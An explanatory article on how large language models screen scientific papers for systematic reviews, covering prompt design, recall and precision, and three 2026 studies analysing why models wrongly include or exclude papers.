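# How language models go wrong when screening scientific literature

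## How a language model screens papers

A systematic review gathers and assesses all the research on one question, using a method fixed in advance. Guideline panels and policy makers use these reviews to judge what the evidence supports, and the people who write them spend much of their time reading papers they end up excluding. Since about 2023, researchers have tried to hand some of that reading to large language models, programs such as OpenAI's GPT series or Meta's Llama that learn statistical patterns from very large amounts of text and respond to instructions in ordinary language. The models are fast and cheap, but they repeatedly make certain mistakes, such as accepting a review article as if it reported a new experiment or rejecting a sound study because its authors used unusual words for what they did.

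### From thousands of records to a few dozen studies

Cochrane's *Selecting studies* (2022), training material from an international organisation that produces medical reviews, divides a review into ten steps. Reviewers first define a question and write their eligibility criteria, the rules for including and excluding papers. Then they search, apply the criteria, collect data from the studies that pass, assess those studies for bias and analyse the results.

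In medicine the criteria usually follow PICOS, which stands for population, intervention, comparator, outcome and study design. Cochrane's *Searching for studies* (2022) gives the example of whether helmets prevent head and facial injuries in cyclists. The population is cyclists, the intervention is helmets, and the design is the randomised controlled trial, which assigns the intervention by chance. Real criteria are more detailed. *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration* (Page, Moher and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a set from a review of care around surgery. The review included trials in adults having non-cardiac surgery other than organ transplants, and excluded trials that measured only lung volumes or biochemical values, without a clinical outcome such as pneumonia.

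A database search returns records, which *The PRISMA 2020 statement* (Page, McKenzie and colleagues, 2021) defines as the titles or abstracts of indexed documents. Reviewers deliberately search broadly and accept many irrelevant records, because authors describe the same thing in different words and a search that aims to miss nothing has to include every synonym. Adding all the PICOS parts to the query would shorten the list, but the guidance page *search strategy development* warns against it because titles and abstracts often describe some of those parts badly or leave them out.

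Screening discards most of the records that a search finds. Tran, Gartlehner and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity, specificity and avoidable workload of using a large language models*, took a random sample of 100 reviews of drug treatments. The median number of records was 662 after the search, 36 after screening of titles and abstracts, and 13 after screening of full texts. Large reviews discard a greater share. *Prevalence of anxiety and depression in breast cancer patients* started with 11,208 records, removed 4,112 duplicates, screened the remaining 7,096 by title and abstract, and assessed 141 full texts. Its main analysis included 52 studies.

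Reviewers apply the same criteria in both rounds of screening, but more strictly in the second. At the title and abstract stage, Cochrane tells them to be inclusive and keep any record that could meet all the criteria. They then read the full texts and keep only the studies that do. In the next step, data extraction, they copy set details of each study that remains, such as its groups, their sizes and their results, into a table.

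Manual screening is slow, and good practice makes it slower. Cochrane's *Selecting studies to include in the review* requires at least two people to decide independently whether each study is eligible, and recommends the same for the first pass through titles and abstracts. *Selecting studies and data extraction*, from Australia's national health research council (NHMRC), lets one person do the first pass to save resources. *Automating literature screening and knowledge synthesis with large language models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one experienced reviewer, screening two records a minute, needs about 83 hours for 10,000 records, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol would take three and a half minutes and cost $41.

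### One model call, step by step

A model call is one request to the model and one reply. The request, or prompt, contains the instructions, the eligibility criteria and the text of a single paper. For the next paper, the software sends the same instructions with new text. *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening* (Hilkenmeier, Stoltenberg and Stierle, 2026) counts this as an advantage over human screeners, because a model's earlier decisions don't influence its later ones, while a person's reading of the criteria can drift over a long week.

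Take an invented review that asks whether text-message reminders raise flu vaccination among older adults, and an invented abstract:

> We randomly assigned 1,840 patients aged 65 or older at twelve general practices to receive a text message two weeks before the flu clinic opened, or to a control group. By 31 December, 61% of the message group and 54% of the control group had been vaccinated.

Set against the criteria, it comes out like this.

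| Part | Criterion | What the abstract contains | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Adults aged 65 or older | Patients aged 65 or older | Yes |
| Intervention | A text-message reminder | A text message before the clinic opened | Yes |
| Comparator | Usual care, without a message | "A control group", with no description | Unclear |
| Outcome | Flu vaccination | Share vaccinated by 31 December | Yes |
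| Study design | Randomised trial | Random assignment | Yes |

The simplest prompt leaves all of this to the model. In *Leveraging LLMs for Title and Abstract Screening for Systematic Review* (2025), it consists of a sentence or two telling the model to act as a reviewer, the criteria, the title and abstract, and an instruction to return only the word "include" or "exclude".

Chauhan, Seidman and colleagues (2026) used a fuller prompt in *Identifying Evidence-Based Nudges in Biomedical Literature with Large Language Models*. They were building a database of nudges, which are changes in how choices are presented that steer behaviour without removing options, and they ran a version of Llama 3.1 8B over about 81,000 articles. Their prompt first describes the model as an expert in behavioural science. It then lists four inclusion criteria (for example, the study must describe an intervention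 that changes how people meet a choice) and five exclusion criteria, which include drug treatments, financial incentives and review articles. It instructs the model to extract the type of nudge, the mental bias it exploits, the problem behaviour and the target behaviour, and to classify the paper as irrelevant if it cannot fill these in. The prompt ends with the article's title, abstract and introduction.

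The model returns a short block of labelled fields in JSON, a text format that other software can read. For the invented abstract, the reply might contain the verdict "include", the intervention "text-message reminder", the target behaviour "flu vaccination", and the reason "Randomised trial of reminders in patients over 65; comparator not described." Chauhan and colleagues had a program check the format of every reply and repeat the call up to twice if it was malformed. This check catches errors such as a missing bracket, but it can't detect a wrong verdict in valid JSON.

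The order of the fields matters because a language model writes its reply from beginning to end. In that prompt the verdict comes first and the reason last, so the reason cannot have shaped the verdict.

Li and colleagues count a paper as relevant only if it meets every inclusion criterion and no exclusion criterion, which is the ordinary rule in systematic reviews. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) likewise treats the overall verdict as an aggregate of decisions on single criteria. Under such a rule, one "no" excludes a paper, so it matters how the model should answer when the abstract lacks the information. Tran and colleagues wrote a separate prompt for each PICOS part and ran them in sequence on GPT-3.5 Turbo, stopping at the first failure. Their sample prompt for the comparator tells the model to answer "NO" if the comparator is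 unclear. That would exclude the invented trial, whose comparator is unclear but probably fits, even though the other four parts fit.

*ReviewPilot* (2026) describes a more lenient design, in which the model gives a one-sentence reason that names the deciding rule and picks one of five levels from "definitely exclude" to "definitely include". Only the two "exclude" levels remove a record. Uncertain records go on to full-text review, much as Cochrane advises. The browser tool in *TiAb Review Plugin* (2026) instead returns a probability of inclusion, along with reasons and highlighted passages that a human reviewer can see next to the abstract.

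The full-text stage uses the same kind of call with a much longer input. If the full paper shows that the control group received usual care, the trial is now eligible and the model can extract its data: 920 patients in each group, with 561 vaccinated in the group that received a message and 497 in the group that didn't. *ReviewPilot* pairs each extracted value with a verbatim excerpt and marks it "verified" if the excerpt occurs in the paper. A person still has to judge whether the excerpt supports the value.

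### What changed from the older classifiers

Screening software existed long before language models. Li and colleagues describe the earlier tools as classifiers that learned from records people had already labelled relevant or irrelevant. Tools such as Abstrackr and ASReview refined this approach by moving the records most likely to be relevant to the front of the queue as the reviewer continued labelling. Both kinds of tool learn from examples and are never given the review's criteria. A classifier trained for one review may therefore not work well for another, and Page and colleagues advise reviewers to use classifiers only on the kind of records they were designed for.

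A prompted model works from the written criteria and can start screening without any labelled papers. This saves reviewers work, but labels also showed them how well the software was doing. Without labels, a team can screen 10,000 records and not know how accurate the model was. Careful teams still label a sample. Tran and colleagues, for instance, developed their prompts by comparing the model's output with human decisions on 10 to 20% of the records.

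### Counting right and wrong decisions

To score a model, researchers compare each of its decisions with a reference label, which is the human decision on the same paper. A true positive is a paper that the model and humans both include, and a true negative is one that both exclude. A false positive is a paper that the model includes but humans exclude, and a false negative is one that the model excludes but humans include.

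Say a search finds 1,000 records, of which 20 are eligible, and the model includes 60.

| | Reference label: include | Reference label: exclude |
|---|---|---|
| **Model includes** | 16 true positives | 44 false positives |
| **Model excludes** | 4 false negatives | 936 true negatives |

Recall, also known as sensitivity, is the share of eligible papers that the model includes: 16 out of 20, or 80%. The other 20% is lost evidence. Precision is the share of the model's inclusions that are eligible, here 16 out of 60, or about 27%. (The share of all decisions that are correct is 95%, which sounds splendid until one notices that a model excluding everything would score 98%.)

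A precision of 27% is realistic. Hilkenmeier and colleagues reanalysed earlier studies that each relied on a single model and found a mean precision of 31%, often alongside high recall. Newer models can do far better. Li and colleagues' scores for GPT-5.6 Sol on three topics in materials science imply a precision above 85% on each, though the labelled samples contained only 200 to 440 papers.

Reference labels are human decisions and can be wrong. Tran and colleagues had the original reviewers recheck every disagreement with GPT-3.5 Turbo across 22,666 records from five reviews, and found 97 records that the reviewers had wrongly excluded and the model had kept. The model's measured errors also depend on which human decision serves as the label. In those five reviews, people kept 1,485 records after reading titles and abstracts, but only 432 after reading full texts. If a model rejects one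 of the 1,053 records dropped between those stages, the rejection counts as a false negative when the labels come from title and abstract screening, but as a correct exclusion when they come from full-text screening.

### Why a missed study costs more

A false positive goes on to full-text screening, where somebody has to read the paper before removing it. In the example above, that means 44 unnecessary readings.

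Nobody reads the full text of a relevant paper that the model wrongly excludes (a false negative). The exclusion also leaves almost no record, because Cochrane asks reviewers to give reasons for notable exclusions at full text but accepts a bare count for records excluded at title and abstract. A published test can detect the error by checking the model's decisions against reference labels, but a live review has no labels for records that only the model has seen, so reviewers can't distinguish the four missing studies from the 936 that were correctly excluded. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd, 2025) treats missing papers as the main risk to a review's validity and describes the loss as potentially irretrievable.

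A model must still exclude some papers, or screening saves no reading. Madeyski and colleagues weigh the two kinds of error by setting how many wrongly included papers count as much as one missed study. They apply a ratio of ten to one to two models from an earlier benchmark, in a biomedical review with 172 eligible papers among about 4,500. Llama 3.1 8B missed 90 eligible papers and wrongly included 281 others, for a weighted error of 1,181. Llama3-Athene 70B wrongly included only 82 papers but missed 125 eligible ones, for a weighted error of 1,332. The smaller model has the lower weighted error at any ratio above about 5.7.

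The same sum can favour the stricter screen. Suppose a looser prompt in the invented example finds 19 of the 20 eligible papers but includes 200 records in all. It finds three more studies than the stricter prompt but adds 137 unnecessary readings, about 46 for each extra study. If missing a study counts as ten times as bad as an unnecessary reading, the stricter prompt is better. The right ratio depends on the review, and Madeyski and colleagues leave it to the people who will use the results. They suggest that a scoping review, which maps the research on a topic, may tolerate missing studies better than a formal systematic review can.

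## Three studies of why screening goes wrong

Counts of false positives and false negatives show how often a model is wrong, but not why. To learn why, someone has to read the misjudged papers and compare each one with the criteria and the model's stated reasons. Three teams published such error analyses in 2026. Chauhan and colleagues looked at mistakes in the screening for their nudge database. In *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening*, Mäntylä, Matsubara and colleagues sorted the disagreements between models and people in six software engineering reviews. In *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials*, Looareesuwan, Ponthongmak and colleagues examined the eligible studies that three models missed in five medical reviews. All the models tested date from 2024 or 2025. Newer models probably make fewer of these errors, so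 the explanations matter more than the error rates.

### Nudges among 12,000 accepted papers

Chauhan and colleagues started with about 8 million articles in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research. A keyword search reduced them to about 440,000, and a program then scored each remaining article:

score = similarity + bonus, where bonus = 0.1 × number of nudge terms, up to a maximum of 0.3

The similarity is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the article's vocabulary overlaps with a list of keywords, with rare words counting for more. Articles get the bonus for terms such as "loss aversion" or "default option" in the title or abstract. About 81,000 articles passed the threshold of 0.12 and went on to the language model.

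That bonus is large compared with the threshold of 0.12. An article with two nudge terms passed whatever the rest of it was about, and an article with one term needed only 0.02 more from similarity. An article that described a nudge in other words had to reach 0.12 on similarity alone. The filter therefore probably removed some of these articles before the language model saw them, but nobody has counted how many.

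The language model was OpenScholar, a version of Llama 3.1 8B. Asai, He and colleagues (*OpenScholar*, 2024) trained it on answers from a larger Llama model, which wrote questions based on paper abstracts and answered them with citations to retrieved passages. Ai2, the institute that helped to build OpenScholar, says in its announcement *Now in Nature* (2026) that the model's purpose is to synthesise scientific literature with citations that readers can verify. That is a different task from deciding whether a single paper meets nine criteria.

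OpenScholar accepted about 12,000 of the 81,000 articles. One expert, who did not see the model's output, then labelled a random sample of 197 accepted papers, classing 86 as nudges and 111 as something else. Chauhan and colleagues ran four configurations on this sample, each with a second prompt that checked the first verdict.

| Configuration | Precision | Recall | F1 | True positives | False positives | False negatives |
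|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B; title, abstract and introduction | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 62 | 37 | 24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B; full text | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 44 | 17 | 42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B; majority of seven runs | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 10 | 0 | 76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro; full text | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 56 | 36 | 30 |

Chauhan and colleagues published only the rates. The counts in the last three columns are whole numbers that reproduce those rates. F1 combines precision and recall into one score, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives.

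All 197 papers come from the 12,000 that OpenScholar had already accepted, so a recall of 72% means that the first configuration kept 72% of the nudges among the 197 on a second look. It doesn't show what share of the nudges in PubMed the system found, or even what share of those in the 81,000 articles that the model read. The model rejected about 69,000 of those articles, and nobody labelled a sample of them. If 1% of the rejected articles were nudges, the model missed about 690, and its recall on the first pass was 88%. If 5% were nudges, it missed about 3,450, and its recall was 60%. Labelling a few hundred rejected articles would have narrowed the range of possible recall.

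The sample is much better evidence about precision. Only 44% of the accepted papers in the sample were nudges, which suggests about 5,200 in the whole set of 12,000 (95% confidence interval roughly 4,400 to 6,100). Chauhan and colleagues call the 12,000 "high-confidence positives", but their own expert's labels suggest that more than half of them were wrong.

This also makes the F1 scores less impressive than they look. A program that accepted all 197 papers without reading them would have a precision of 0.44 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of about 0.61. The best configuration reached 0.67, and Llama with the full text fell just short of the do-nothing program. (Part of the blame belongs to F1, which ignores true negatives.)

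The differences between configurations come from only a few papers. Llama with the short input found six more nudges than Gemini 2.5 Pro and made about one more false positive. Gemini read full texts, though, so both the model and the input length differed. Comparing Llama on the two inputs is cleaner because the model stays the same. With the full text, Llama found 18 fewer nudges and made 20 fewer false positives, so it was stricter but not much more accurate.

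A single expert's labels are a weak standard for a concept as loose as a nudge. The expert counted one discrete choice experiment as a nudge, although such experiments ask people what they would prefer and need not deliver any intervention. Nobody labelled the sample a second time, so it is unknown how often another expert would have disagreed. *Analysis of article screening and data extraction performance* gives some idea, from a test of an AI screening platform on 160 abstracts. The human reviewers disagreed with each other on 22 of the abstracts, and the platform made 6 of its 29 errors on those 22.

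In explaining the errors, Chauhan and colleagues describe models that found interventions in loosely related text, accepted systematic reviews, and rejected nudges that had unusual names or formed part of a larger programme. Data extraction also became less consistent for studies with several nudges or several arms. They illustrate the screening errors with eight papers but do not count them by type. The four configurations made about 260 wrong decisions in total, many on the same papers, so the eight examples show that these errors happen but not how common each one is. All four false positives in the examples come from Llama with the short input, and all four false negatives come from full-text runs. The examples therefore can't show whether a longer input changes the kind of mistake a model makes.

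### Disagreements in six software engineering reviews

Mäntylä and colleagues did count errors. People and models independently screened the titles and abstracts of 1,044 papers from six reviews, and the researchers then examined the disagreements. The prompts were zero-shot, meaning they gave the criteria but no worked examples. GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash screened all six reviews, and Claude Haiku 4.5 also screened the last one. A paper counted as included if any model accepted it in the first five reviews, but all three had to accept it in the last.

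| Review topic | Papers | Included by people | Included by models | Reported kappa | Does kappa fit the counts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | 137 | 15 | 32 | 0.52 | Yes |
| Expert judgment in effort estimation | 100 | 6 | 7 | 0.75 | Yes |
| Women in open source | 100 | 38 | 35 | 0.56 | No |
| Generative AI in education | 100 | 8 | 23 | 0.71 | No; at most 0.45 |
| AI for software testing, 2023 | 162 | 31 | 21 | 0.73 | Yes |
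| AI for software testing, industry | 445 | 33 | 43 | 0.77 | Yes |

Cohen's kappa measures how far two sets of decisions agree beyond what chance would produce, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The formula is

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two of the six kappa values can't be right as reported. In the education review, people included 8 of 100 papers and the models included 23. Even if all 8 were among the 23, they would still disagree on 15 papers, so observed agreement is at best 0.85. Chance agreement is 0.08 × 0.23 + 0.92 × 0.77, or about 0.73. Kappa is therefore at most 0.45, well below both the reported 0.71 and the bottom of the published range of 0.52 to 0.77.

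For the review of women in open source, which included 38 papers to the models' 35, no number of shared papers would give the reported 0.56. The nearest possible values are 0.55 and 0.59. The reported figure does fit the 18 missed papers and one extra paper that Mäntylä and colleagues coded for this review, but those counts imply that the models included 21 papers rather than 35.

They chose GPT-4.1 mini because it had ranked first in an earlier benchmark, *SESR-Eval* (Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä, 2025), which tested nine models on 34,528 records from 24 software engineering reviews. Its accuracy was the highest, at 90%, but excluding every record would have been 88% accurate. GPT-4.1 mini had a precision of 0.60 and a recall of only 0.43, while GPT-4o had a precision of 0.40 and a recall of 0.66. Results also differed more between reviews than between the better models. Average recall across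 the nine models ranged from 0.28 in one review to 0.86 in another. The results of an analysis of six reviews may therefore depend as much on the reviews' topics as on the models.

Mäntylä and colleagues sorted the disagreements into seven patterns. One researcher grouped the cases into themes, which others revised in discussion until they all agreed. The numbers below are totals across the six reviews.

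| Pattern | What goes wrong | False negatives | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term boundary | Model and people draw the limits of a concept differently | 12 | 7 |
| Missing information | The abstract doesn't contain enough to decide | 10 | 3 |
| Keyword overweighting | A matching word outweighs the context | 0 | 8 |
| Side topic | The topic is present or close by, but isn't the paper's focus | 5 | 18 |
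| Wrong topic inference | The model infers a topic or setting that the text doesn't support | 14 | 22 |
| Human error | People change their decision after reading the model's reasons | 4 | 1 |
| Criteria combination | The model applies "and" where the review meant "or" | 4 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **49** | **59** |

The study's text and table give slightly different totals for two patterns. The totals in the text are 32 cases of wrong topic inference and 18 of term boundaries, while those in the table add up to 36 and 19.

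The 49 false negatives do not measure recall, because a paper could enter the analysis when any single model disagreed with the people, even if another model had accepted it. In the time-pressure review, the table lists 13 false negatives, although people included only 15 papers. The inclusion counts and kappa for that review imply that the two models together missed just one. The models also did not cause all 49. The four under "human error" are eligible papers that people had overlooked and a model had found. Four more came to light after the researchers noticed that they had set up the time-pressure criteria wrongly, since meeting either of two inclusion criteria should have been enough.

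False positives and false negatives have different causes in this table. Of the 59 false positives, 48 (81%) came from keyword overweighting, side topics or wrong topic inference. In these cases, the abstract usually contained suggestive words that the model weighted too heavily. Of the 49 false negatives, 22 (45%) came from term boundaries or missing information, where the abstract didn't name the review's topic explicitly or left out information the model needed.

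The result for false positives is fairly robust. Two repeated mistakes account for 28 of the 59: accepting papers that mentioned time pressure only in passing (15) and inferring an educational setting that the abstract didn't mention (13). Without them, the same three patterns still account for 20 of the remaining 31, or 65%. The result for false negatives is weaker, because 13 of the 22 cases come from the review of women in open source. In the other five reviews, term boundaries and missing information account for only 9 of 31 false negatives, and wrong topic inference is the largest group, with 14.

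The rule for combining the models' decisions also affected which errors were available to study. In the industry review, Gemini 2.5 Flash treated almost any claim of industrial relevance as evidence that a study had taken place in the software industry. Under the other reviews' rule, Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini would have included 228 papers, against 33 for the human judge, and kappa would have been 0.13. At least 195 of those papers would have been false positives, more than three times the total in the table. Mäntylä and colleagues instead required all three models to agree, partly because they would otherwise have had too many disagreements to read, and only 13 false positives from this review entered the analysis.

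The human decisions also have weaknesses. For both reviews of AI in software testing, a single researcher made the decisions used as reference labels. Decisions by two experts can also vary a little. *AISysRev* (Huotala, Kuutila and colleagues, 2026), which describes the screening software that Mäntylä and colleagues used, reports a trial on the same 137 time-pressure papers. Two specialists in the topic kept 13 papers instead of 15 and judged 24 to be borderline.

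### Eligible studies missed in five medical reviews

Looareesuwan and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 on five reviews from their own department at Mahidol University in Bangkok. Two reviews covered treatments (surgical mesh to prevent hernias and antiviral drugs after kidney transplants), two covered emulated trials, which analyse routine patient data to imitate a randomised trial, and one covered the cost-effectiveness of heart failure drugs. Each model screened the titles and abstracts of 10,819 records, of which 181 were eligible.

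For each review, the lead researchers picked two eligible and three ineligible papers, and the team revised the prompt using those five, aiming for 100% recall however many false positives that produced. The model had to treat missing or unclear information as meeting the criterion when screening titles and abstracts, but as a reason to exclude the paper when screening full texts.

| Model | Eligible papers missed at title and abstract, of 181 | False positives at title and abstract | Recall by review, title and abstract | Recall by review, full text |
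|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2 | 645 | 90–100% | 83–100% |
| Llama 3.1 | 5 | 850 | 90–100% | 93–100% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 33 | 229 | 77–89% | 67–90% |

Gemini and Llama missed very few eligible papers, but about four in five of the papers they accepted were ineligible. Qwen accepted far fewer papers and missed 18% of the eligible ones.

The two recall columns report separate tests. For the full-text stage, each model received the papers it had accepted at the first stage plus the eligible ones it had rejected. In real use, those rejected papers would not reach the second stage. In the review of statins, for example, Qwen missed 7 of 30 eligible papers at the first stage and 10 of 30 at the second. Run in sequence, the two stages would have missed between 10 and 17.

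Gemini's recall fell from 100% to between 83% and 93% at full text in the two reviews of emulated trials. The rule for unclear information changed at the same time as the length of the text, so either change could explain the drop. Length is a plausible cause because Llama 3.1 8B also lost recall with full texts in the nudge study, and Chauhan and colleagues suggest that long papers distract the model.

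Looareesuwan and colleagues group the errors into three classes:

- A **conceptual knowledge** failure means that the model doesn't recognise a medical equivalent or relationship, such as a coronary procedure that counts as a valid intervention.
- A **logical** failure means that it misapplies the rules, for instance by requiring every item on a list when any one of them would do.
- An **evidence identification** failure means that it doesn't find the relevant information in a long or dense document.

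Gemini's errors were mostly about the population, particularly when a paper only implied who the patients were. Llama had trouble with comparators and with recognising emulated trials, and Qwen had trouble with "any of" lists and outcomes.

These profiles are based on limited evidence. Llama missed 5 eligible papers at the first stage and 7 at the second, so the description of its typical errors is based on at most 12 decisions, some perhaps about the same paper. Gemini missed 2 at the first stage and between 8 and 12 at the second, depending on the run. Only Qwen, which missed 33 and 31, made enough errors for a pattern to be convincing. The main article doesn't give the number of errors in each class. The analysis also leaves out false positives, although the three models made more than 1,700 at the title and abstract stage alone.

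The reference labels also differ in quality. Two people independently selected the studies for three of the reviews. For the two reviews of emulated trials, one person first selected the studies and senior colleagues checked the selection.

### Comparing the categories

The three teams classify errors differently. Chauhan and colleagues mostly describe the misjudged paper, which may be a review, use unusual terms, or make the nudge hard to spot within a larger programme. Mäntylä and colleagues attribute errors to the term, the abstract, the model, the human or the way the criteria fit together. Looareesuwan and colleagues classify errors by the ability that failed. *AI-Assisted Systematic Literature Review of the Economic Burden of Pneumococcal Disease* includes a smaller analysis, which classifies errors by the criterion the system misread. Its false positives had the wrong type of outcome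 or the wrong population, while its false negatives came from misreading the required study design.

The same mistake can therefore be classified in four ways. Suppose a model screening for the invented review of flu vaccination reminders rejects a trial of "proactive digital outreach" because the abstract never mentions a text-message reminder. Chauhan and colleagues would classify this as unusual terminology. Mäntylä and colleagues would probably classify it under term boundaries, and Looareesuwan and colleagues under conceptual knowledge. In the pneumococcal scheme, it is an error about the intervention.

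Similar names can also refer to different problems. Mäntylä and colleagues use "missing information" for information that is absent from the abstract. In an evidence identification failure, the information is in the document but the model overlooks it. A model that reads more accurately would fix that failure, but missing information calls for a rule about what to do when the abstract lacks the information.

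"Wrong topic inference", the largest pattern in the software engineering study, combines different kinds of error. In some cases, one model inferred an educational setting without support from the text. In others, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a correct reason and then the wrong verdict, apparently because an exclusion criterion contained the word "not". Looareesuwan and colleagues would call the second kind logical failures. Criteria combination accounts for only four of the 49 false negatives, but adding the mishandled negations would make logical failures a more common cause than the table shows.

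The studies differ on how much missing information matters. It caused 10 of the 49 false negatives in the software engineering study, whereas Looareesuwan and colleagues conclude that missing information alone did not cause most of the errors in their reviews. The instructions probably explain much of the difference. AISysRev takes its answer format from SESR-Eval, where the model is instructed to answer "true" when a criterion is "clearly met", and an abstract that doesn't mention a criterion can hardly meet it clearly. In the medical reviews, the models were instructed to let such abstracts through. Prompt writers can therefore partly control how often missing information leads to a wrong exclusion.

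Only the nudge and software engineering studies offer an explanation for false positives, and they largely agree that models wrongly inferred a topic or an intervention from words that were merely nearby. That agreement carries some weight because the subjects, prompts and most of the models were different. There is less evidence about review articles. Chauhan and colleagues call them a common source of false positives, but neither of the other two studies has a category for them. With multi-arm studies, Llama 3.1 misread comparators during screening and OpenScholar extracted data less consistently, but neither observation comes with a count.

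## Finding an intervention that is not in the paper

A paper can mention a review's topic several times without reporting a study of it. When a model accepts such a paper, the reasons it gives sometimes show which words misled it. Chauhan and colleagues published the reasons Llama 3.1 8B gave when it wrongly accepted four papers as nudge studies. One was a protocol for a systematic review, an error that has different causes. The others were a design paper for a website, an account of a hospital initiative and a count of people wearing masks.

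### Three papers that became nudge studies

*Designing an Internet Intervention for Emerging Adults Who Experience Troubled Relationships* describes how Draucker, Martsolf and colleagues built an online programme for people aged 18 to 25. Users watch four videos and write four stories about their own relationships, and trained advisers reply to each story. The paper covers the theory and design decisions but has no results, because pilot testing was still under way. *A feasibility test of an online intervention to prevention dating violence* (Draucker, Martsolf and colleagues, 2019) later reported a first test of the programme with 14 college women.

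The model got most of the programme right, including the story writing and the advisers. But it added that the programme used nudge types "including messenger and default" and exploited "loss aversion and framing". A messenger nudge relies on who delivers the information, so the advisers partly justify that label. The programme doesn't pre-select an option, as a default nudge would. Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, isn't in the paper either. The programme does send automatic email reminders, which are a recognised kind of nudge, but the model doesn't mention them in the published excerpt of its reasoning.

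(The advisers first appear well after the introduction, although this configuration was supposed to give the model only the title, abstract and introduction. The software apparently passed on more of the paper than that.)

The second paper describes how the University of Utah's health system tried to improve its patients' experience, partly by posting their ratings and comments online. The model called the posting a messenger nudge. It also reported a default nudge that worked "by pre-selecting an option to improve patient satisfaction". The prompt defines a default as a nudge that "pre-selects an option to encourage a behavior". The model repeated this definition with a new ending and never said what the option was.

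The University of Utah's *Building an Exceptional Patient Experience* (2015) is a closer call than the first paper. It describes an initiative in which doctors received scorecards comparing them with their department peers. Such comparisons are a common nudge, and the prompt lists social norms as a type of nudge. The expert rejected the paper because the initiative changed a whole organisation instead of targeting individuals. A reviewer with a looser rule might have kept it, though not for the default that the model described.

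The third paper has no intervention. For *Dynamics of Mask Use as a Prevention Strategy against SARS-CoV-2 in Panama*, Fernández-Marín, Bruner-Montero and colleagues (2021) stationed observers in public places from August to December 2020 and recorded which masks, if any, pedestrians wore. They made 64,650 observations. The share of people in surgical masks rose from 58% to 79% over the period, and mask use was lowest in residential neighbourhoods.

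The model described a study "promoting the use of surgical masks over cloth masks" and encouraging mask use in the suburbs "through targeted messaging". Nobody in the study promoted anything or sent any messages; the model had presented two observations as the aims of a campaign. A likely source of the error is the recommendation at the end of the abstract for "behavioral nudges to increase acceptance" of masks in this and future pandemics. The same phrase may have helped the paper pass the keyword filter, which was applied before the model screened it.

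The abstract also contains a good reason to reject the paper, because masks were mandatory in Panama and a nudge leaves people free to choose. Chauhan and colleagues attribute the error to confusing a population-level policy with an individual nudge. A more basic problem is that the researchers only counted people and didn't test a policy either.

The model seems to have taken some of its answers from the prompt instead of the papers. The study prints the model's output or reasoning for six papers that the model accepted, including the four errors and two that Chauhan and colleagues present as nudge studies. Loss aversion appears in five of the six, including the output for a motivational programme for young people with HIV and a decision aid for men with prostate cancer. Chauhan and colleagues had prompted the model to name the biases behind each intervention, and gave "loss aversion, status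 quo bias, anchoring" as examples. For the prostate cancer paper, the model returned the first two in that order. Six hand-picked papers are not enough to show that the model does this regularly.

### How the prompt may have contributed

Chauhan and colleagues report no comparison between versions of this prompt, so what follows is inferred from its wording. In the prompt's final step, the model must reject a paper if it couldn't fill in the nudge fields, and "otherwise, confirm it" as a nudge study.

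Taken literally, that last instruction makes the exclusion criteria irrelevant. A policy paper or a review passes if the model can fill in the fields, which is easy to do. One of the nudge types, "affect", covers anything that evokes an emotional response to drive action, and that includes much health communication.

The decision is supposed to depend on the extracted details, but the output format puts the decision first. Once the model has written "true", it is likely to continue with details that fit that answer and a reason that supports them. The prompt also forbids unnecessary explanation outside the template, so the model has no room to work through the criteria before answering.

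The prompt makes false positives more likely, but it can't be the whole explanation. The model rejected most of the 81,000 articles it screened, and in a published example it left every nudge field blank for a review article about the sense of smell.

Asking for the reasoning first doesn't guarantee that the answer will follow from it, either. The second prompt in the same study, which checks the first verdict, asks for reasoning before the answer, but it begins with the claim it is meant to test, so the model again starts from a conclusion. Some of the published reasons for the false positives probably come from this check, since one of them uses the phrase "excessive financial rewards", which appears in the checking prompt but not in the main one. Chauhan and colleagues thought that the checks sometimes produced "post hoc justifications", or reasons made up to fit a decision already made.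 They connect this with earlier work by Turpin and colleagues on models whose step-by-step explanations don't reflect what produced the answer.

In an early version of their prompt for medical reviews, Looareesuwan and colleagues asked for "True" or "False" before the justification. The next version had the model identify what in the abstract related to each part of the criteria, and judge whether it matched, before answering. They credit the step-by-step structure with better accuracy, but the main article has no separate scores for the two versions. The new version also added rules for handling missing information, so comparing the two would not have isolated the effect of order.

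### Four other routes to a wrong inclusion

A model can also accept an unsuitable paper without inventing a campaign or a default option. The cases below, mostly from the software engineering reviews that Mäntylä and colleagues analysed, differ in what the model did with the text.

Models sometimes accept a paper because it shares a keyword with the review's topic. In the review of women in open source, a model accepted a study of people managing type 1 diabetes because it mentioned open-source software for insulin delivery. In a review of AI for software testing, a model accepted a paper on hardware testing, although the exclusion criteria named hardware testing. Six of the eight false positives that Mäntylä and colleagues attributed to keywords came from the review about industry.

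GPT-4o made similar mistakes in medicine. Zou, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the screening gap but not the writing gap*, used it to screen records for two reviews of liver disease. One asked whether anticoagulants help patients who already have a clot in the portal vein, which carries blood to the liver. The model included papers that covered the right drugs and disease but were about preventing such clots in patients who did not yet have one.

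In Zou and colleagues' other review, on the drug carvedilol, the published rates are consistent with the model finding 13 of 14 eligible papers and wrongly accepting about 28. The false positive rate was only 4%, but about two-thirds of the papers the model accepted were ineligible. Accepting some of the 28 may have been reasonable, because they describe papers whose abstracts contained relevant keywords and that failed a criterion only when the full text was assessed.

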